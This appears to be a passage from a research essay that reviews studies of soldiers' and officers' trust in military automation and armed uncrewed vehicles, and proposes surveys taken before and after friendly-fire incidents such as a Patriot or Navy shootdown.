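Trials with real equipment involve less speculation than surveys. In 2020, army crews worked with armed uncrewed vehicles in live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado. Schaefer, of the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the teams often met the relevant gunnery standards, but trust across the crews was low to moderate and soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand. Even with good results, the soldiers evidently did not rely fully on the automation. They might have seen it make errors, or they might have found manual control more familiar or easier.

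*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* describes an online experiment in which civilians and military personnel searched a house with advice from an artificial teammate. Halfway through, the teammate gave incorrect advice. The researchers studied whether trust was affected by the teammate admitting uncertainty or apologising. The experiment resembles a close call more than the surveys do, but it measured trust in an adviser and did not test whether participants would restrict a weapon or let it fire without approval.

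No published survey appears to have measured whether air defence crews became more or less willing to use automatic fire after a close call, and the study Hawley led after the 2003 Patriot shootdowns did not measure this either. Crews who have cancelled a mistaken launch would be especially valuable to interview, because they know that the computer was wrong and that somebody caught the error.

Evidence from serving senior commanders is also thin. The closest sample is Lushenko's war college officers, many of whom had combat experience, but he does not report whether those who had seen a friendly-fire incident answered differently. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of another group of rising officers, students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course, conducted in 2023 and 2025 on the acceptability of military AI.

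Repeated surveys could help if an incident happened between two rounds. The officers Lushenko surveyed answered 14 months before the *Gettysburg* shot down a US fighter. The West Point cadets took their test five months after that shootdown but before the Navy published its findings. Researchers would need to ask similar officers the same questions before and after an incident, and include a group that had heard little about it. They would also need to ask about particular choices, such as whether to allow automatic fire at aircraft, because an officer's general trust in AI may not predict which mode he would permit.
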